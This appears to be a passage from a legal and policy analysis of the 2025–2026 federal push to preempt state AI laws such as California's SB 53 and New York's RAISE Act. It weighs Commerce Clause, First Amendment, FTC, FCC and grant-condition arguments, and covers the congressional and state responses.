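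Lawyers had reason to expect a federal challenge. A draft of the December 2025 order, leaked in November, criticised SB 53, but the signed version dropped the passage. The signed order's provisions on compelled disclosure still threatened SB 53 and AB 2013, because both laws consist largely of disclosure duties.

### xAI's suit over training data

The department could have supported xAI, which sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. The company argued that the law violated its free speech rights and would force it to reveal trade secrets about how it trains its models. CGTN (2026) reported that Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on 5 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to succeed.

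Bernal's ruling is more useful to a state than Frank's, which rested on delay and the balance of harms. Bernal considered the strength of the claims and found them too weak at that stage, though he could still decide differently on a fuller record. xAI could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, without waiting for a final judgment. It is unclear how far any appeal had progressed by early December.

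The Civil Rights Act provision that the department used in Colorado applies only to equal protection claims, so it would not have helped here. The department could still have filed a statement of interest, as it did in Minnesota. It may have seen little to gain from backing a weak claim, or it may have been waiting for the overdue Commerce list.

California's own enforcement may give the department another opening. On 15 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It is unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53. If it does, OpenAI could argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional, and the department could file in support.

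### Does SB 53 burden interstate commerce too much?

Suppose a Texas developer trains a frontier model in the state, earns $2 billion a year and sells a chatbot nationwide. It could challenge SB 53 under the dormant Commerce Clause by trying to show that the law discriminates against out-of-state companies, controls conduct in other states or burdens interstate commerce excessively.

Discrimination is the least promising argument. The same computing power and revenue thresholds apply to companies in Austin and San Francisco. Since many of the largest developers are Californian, much of the cost falls on the state's own industry.

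The developer's objection that California is controlling activity in other states is more substantial. SB 53 applies to work its engineers do in Texas, including on models that no Californian customer has used. But *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes this argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' claim that a law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. It interpreted the older cases they relied on as cases about discrimination.

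The Texas company could reply that the pork law set a condition for selling in California, while SB 53's duties begin when a developer trains a model. The *Ross* majority distinguished an earlier case about a state law that directly regulated transactions between outsiders with no connection to the state. That distinction might help a developer without Californian customers, staff or investors, but probably not one that sells its chatbot to millions of Californians. Such a company could still contest the rules on models it uses only internally.

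The remaining test, known as the *Pike* test after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), weighs a law's burdens against its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, but the justices disagreed about why. Three thought judges could not sensibly weigh economic costs against moral benefits. Six would not abandon the test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. A challenge to SB 53 could therefore survive an early motion to dismiss.

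The department's strongest argument would be that state laws are burdensome in combination. California allows 15 days to report most critical incidents, New York allows 72 hours, and Illinois requires audits. If 20 more states passed their own laws, a developer might need a separate compliance process for each, while California's law would protect its residents only against disasters that may never happen.

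California would answer that a company can meet both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, and can publish the same safety framework everywhere. The cost is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, especially because several leading developers published such frameworks before the law required it. If the state can prove the allegations in its OpenAI lawsuit, it could also cite the cybersecurity incidents described there as evidence that the risk is more than speculative. California has the stronger position on the current record, because the department would have to show a burden from SB 53 itself, not only from laws that other states might pass.

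### When may a state require disclosures?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts often apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech, but they are more lenient about factual disclosures in commerce, such as food labels. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome.

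AB 2013 fits this rule fairly well. Whether a dataset contains copyrighted books is a fact about the company's product, even if the company would rather not reveal it. The trade secret claim is separate and depends on how much detail the state demands.

SB 53 is harder to classify because it covers both facts and judgements. A model's release date is a fact, and whether a safety incident occurred is usually one too. Assessing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon involves prediction, and experts disagree about such predictions.

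The Texas developer would rely on two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not require online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies explain how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought both laws required companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. The developer would argue that SB 53 likewise makes it discuss "catastrophic risk" in the state's terms, even if it considers the idea exaggerated.

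California's best reply is that those laws concerned how companies judged other people's speech, while SB 53 concerns the physical dangers of a company's own product. SB 53 does not prescribe a conclusion, so a developer may report that it found little risk, provided the statement is not materially false or misleading. The state could compare this with securities law, which has long required companies to tell investors about the risks they face, including risks that call for judgement.

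The requirements to report incidents and disclose basic product information would probably survive. The requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is more vulnerable, because the Ninth Circuit has been wary of compelling companies to state opinions, even about their own operations. A judge could strike down that requirement and leave the others in place.

The department would also have difficulty making the speech argument alone, because the federal government has no free speech rights of its own at stake. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), an appeals court held that the federal government could not sue to protect individuals' constitutional rights without authority from Congress. Supporting a developer that had already sued would be safer, but a developer that depends on public trust may not want to challenge a safety disclosure law.

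## The dispute over federal preemption and the reactions to it

An executive order does not itself preempt state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not to a President's instructions to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not displace Texas's limits on repeat petitions by prisoners. To challenge a state AI law, the Justice Department therefore needs a conflicting federal statute, an authorised regulation or a constitutional violation.

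Because there is no general federal AI statute, the department relies mainly on constitutional arguments. The law firm Manatt, in *The Coming AI Preemption War*, called these arguments neither frivolous nor close to settled law. The December 2025 order assigned tasks to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FCC in an attempt to give the department more legal grounds.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

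The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The order gave the agency until 11 March 2026 to issue a statement on "truthful outputs". The commissioners voted 2-0 to publish a proposal, which the FTC (2026) announced on 1 July, and took comments until the end of that month. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still a proposal with no effective date, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

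A practice is deceptive under section 5 if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions. The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards another goal, such as an ideological one. Errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC would not accept compliance with state law as a defence. The FTC concludes that section 5 preempts a state law that requires such steering.

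A state law might lead the developer of the résumé-screening tool in the Colorado example to change the scoring so that more women pass. Under the FTC's theory, the developer might then be deceiving a hospital that bought the tool to find the best-qualified applicants. But the FTC accepts that a prominent, truthful disclosure can prevent deception, so the developer could obey both laws by telling the hospital how the tool scores people.

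This is a serious weakness, because the simplest kind of implied preemption requires that a company be unable to obey both federal and state law. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that usually favours light regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made obeying both impossible. It considered the argument that state laws obstruct the purposes of the FTC Act even weaker. The FTC could reply, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that some state laws push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. However, many product rules have that effect, and states have enforced their own consumer laws alongside section 5 for decades.

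The FTC's main example, Colorado, gives its argument little support. The agency acknowledges that the state repealed its 2024 law, but objects that the replacement could still make developers liable when their customers discriminate. The replacement mostly requires notices, explanations and human review, which do not change what a model produces.

Even a final statement would have little legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), from another law firm, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. They tell companies how an agency plans to use its powers, but they do not bind courts. In a comment for 21 attorneys general, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that only Congress or the courts can determine that federal law preempts state law. It cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), where the Supreme Court held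 that an agency may preempt state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court also refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's assertion, in the introduction to a rule, that its decisions on drug labels preempted state lawsuits. This was partly because the agency had given states no chance to comment on that position. The FTC did ask for comments, which removes that objection but does not give it more power. To issue a binding rule on a deceptive practice, it would have to show that the practice is widespread and offer a hearing, which could take years.

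The proposal could also cause trouble for the companies it is supposed to help. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office pointed out that developers already adjust their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or for sexual images of children. Developers may not know which adjustments the FTC would consider ideological. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that terms such as "accuracy" are vague and that the FTC would be interfering with their speech. xAI made very similar objections to Colorado's law.

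### The FCC's authority over AI models

The FCC regulates communications networks, and no statute gives it general authority over AI models. Before the December order, in a September 2025 inquiry into obstacles to building broadband lines, the FCC asked whether state AI laws were among them. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that industry groups urged the FCC to rely on section 253 of the Communications Act. That section lets the FCC preempt state rules that prevent a company from providing telecommunications services.

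A state rule that stopped a telephone company from using AI to manage its network might qualify. A duty to publish a safety framework, or to explain a rejected job application, seems much less likely to stop anyone from offering telephone service. Twenty-three attorneys general told the FCC that none of their AI laws was "remotely related" to the entry or operation of telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to preempt these laws (EPIC, 2026).

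The 2019 ruling in *Mozilla v. FCC* supports them. A federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The FCC had decided that it lacked authority to impose such rules, and the court held that the agency could not preempt state law in an area it had no power to regulate. The FCC's claim to authority over AI models is weaker than its claim over broadband was, since broadband at least runs over communications networks.

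FCC chair Brendan Carr said in December 2025 that the agency would open the proceeding the order called for and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. It is unclear whether he has opened it. Under the order, his deadline depends on the Commerce Department's overdue list of state laws.

### Pressure through federal grants

The order's threat to withhold money could lead states to change their laws without preempting them, but it also has legal problems. Manatt expects states to rely on *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten to withhold states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the programme. The comparison is imperfect because Medicaid money made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, while the leftover broadband money is a one-off sum that a state could more easily refuse.

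The states' better argument is that Congress never authorised the condition. Congress controls federal spending, and it did not create the broadband programme to influence AI policy. The administration could win this dispute only by showing that the programme's statute permits the condition.

### The case for one national rule

The practical case for preemption is stronger than the agencies' legal authority. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so a large state's strict rules can in effect govern people who cannot vote there. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in 2025 that a moratorium on state AI laws would help small companies succeed and would not be a favour to large ones, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

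S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. That figure does not measure the harm that state laws might prevent.

The industry is divided over preemption. A coalition of technology companies lobbied for it in late 2025, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 as too blunt. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53. A law that requires developers to publish safety plans is less of a burden on a company that already does so, and it holds competitors to the same requirement.

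There is also tension within the administration. The White House has asked Congress for a federal framework, but Blanche said of new AI laws in September 2026 that "we don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). He pointed to existing law and favoured cautious enforcement. He may have been rejecting only new restrictions on companies. But if Congress passes nothing, the department will have to keep challenging state laws without the express preemption that would make its cases much easier.

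### The case for keeping state laws

State officials of both parties object most strongly to preemption that removes state rules without replacing them. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to regulate AI immediately. They also wanted Congress to leave state AI rules in place and let attorneys general enforce the federal ones, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Federal rules would then be a minimum that states could exceed. That would protect residents of states with no AI laws, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

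Many Republicans outside Washington share the objection. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed preemption in late 2025, and more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress opposing it, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet. Some who had supported Trump on most other issues saw this one as a matter of states' rights. Democrats were divided too. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium even though he had signed his state's 2024 law.

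AI safety groups, whose concern is narrower, regard state laws as the main binding safeguards on the most capable models while Congress has passed none. Without SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, a developer could drop its safety framework or keep an incident secret without breaking any AI-specific law. *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, urges legislators to defend their authority for the broader purpose of protecting constituents.

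The state frontier AI laws provide modest safeguards, because they mainly require transparency. A strong federal law could therefore protect people better, even if it replaced them. Safety advocates have a reason to accept preemption if they expect Congress to pass such a law, but if they expect a weak one, they would be giving up existing rules for very little in return.

### Congress, from the 99 to 1 vote to the 2026 elections

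The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of Trump's main budget bill. Senators cut it to five years, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had calculated that the moratorium would block at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars.

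The vote overstates how widespread the opposition was. A compromise had collapsed shortly before, and Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to remove the provision once it was going to lose. He and the White House tried again that autumn. Supporters wanted to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but Republican leaders left it out in early December, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). The proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Trump signed the executive order about a week later.

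In March 2026 the White House published the framework that the order had called for. In it, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to leave them their general powers over matters such as fraud and child safety. The framework was a set of recommendations and did not itself preempt any state law.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft in June. It would bar state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. The focus on development would probably put SB 53 and the other frontier laws at risk, while laws on how employers or landlords use AI would be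 safer.

The three-year limit made the draft easier for Democrats to consider than a ten-year ban, because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing more. But developers can release several generations of models in that time. One safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

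By September, warnings from industry leaders had made AI regulation more urgent, but the parties' leaders in the House disagreed about whether Congress should act. Speaker Mike Johnson told AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate legislation, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Most members then left to campaign.

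Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concluded that the result had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. The outgoing majorities could still try before the new Congress meets in January, but they would need Democratic votes in the Senate, where most bills require 60.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The day after the election, he estimated that Democrats might hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even then, they would need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills, and they would be well short of the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto. Trump could therefore insist on preemption before signing a bill.

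Democrats disagree on whether to accept limited preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. Trahan was willing to suspend some state laws for three years, but the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) had voted by a large majority to oppose preemption in the defence bill. A bargain is possible, but a bill that only blocks state laws now has very little chance of passing.

The new majorities can also affect the Task Force directly. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists investigations and spending negotiations among their powers. They could call Blanche to explain how the department chooses which states to challenge, or try to bar it from spending money on such cases. Trump would have to sign any spending ban, but he might accept one as part of a larger budget deal.

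### What the states did

States kept legislating after Trump signed the order. Eight days later, on 19 December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

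Hochul presented the law as building on California's, but the two are not identical, and each new law can widen the differences between states. California added laws on AI auditing in September 2026.

States have also turned to laws that do not mention AI. In October eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws, which apply to any business. These laws would be difficult for the Task Force to challenge because they predate the current AI industry and striking one down would also affect sales of other products, such as cars and mattresses. Even supporters of preemption have usually promised to leave such laws in place. Obernolte, for example, rejected the claim that the 2025 moratorium would stop states from using consumer law against fraud and deception by AI companies.

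General consumer law can only partly replace the frontier laws. It usually lets a state act only after a company has misled or harmed someone, and it does not require a developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident. A state that lost its AI statutes could still sue OpenAI, but it would have to learn of the problem without those required disclosures.
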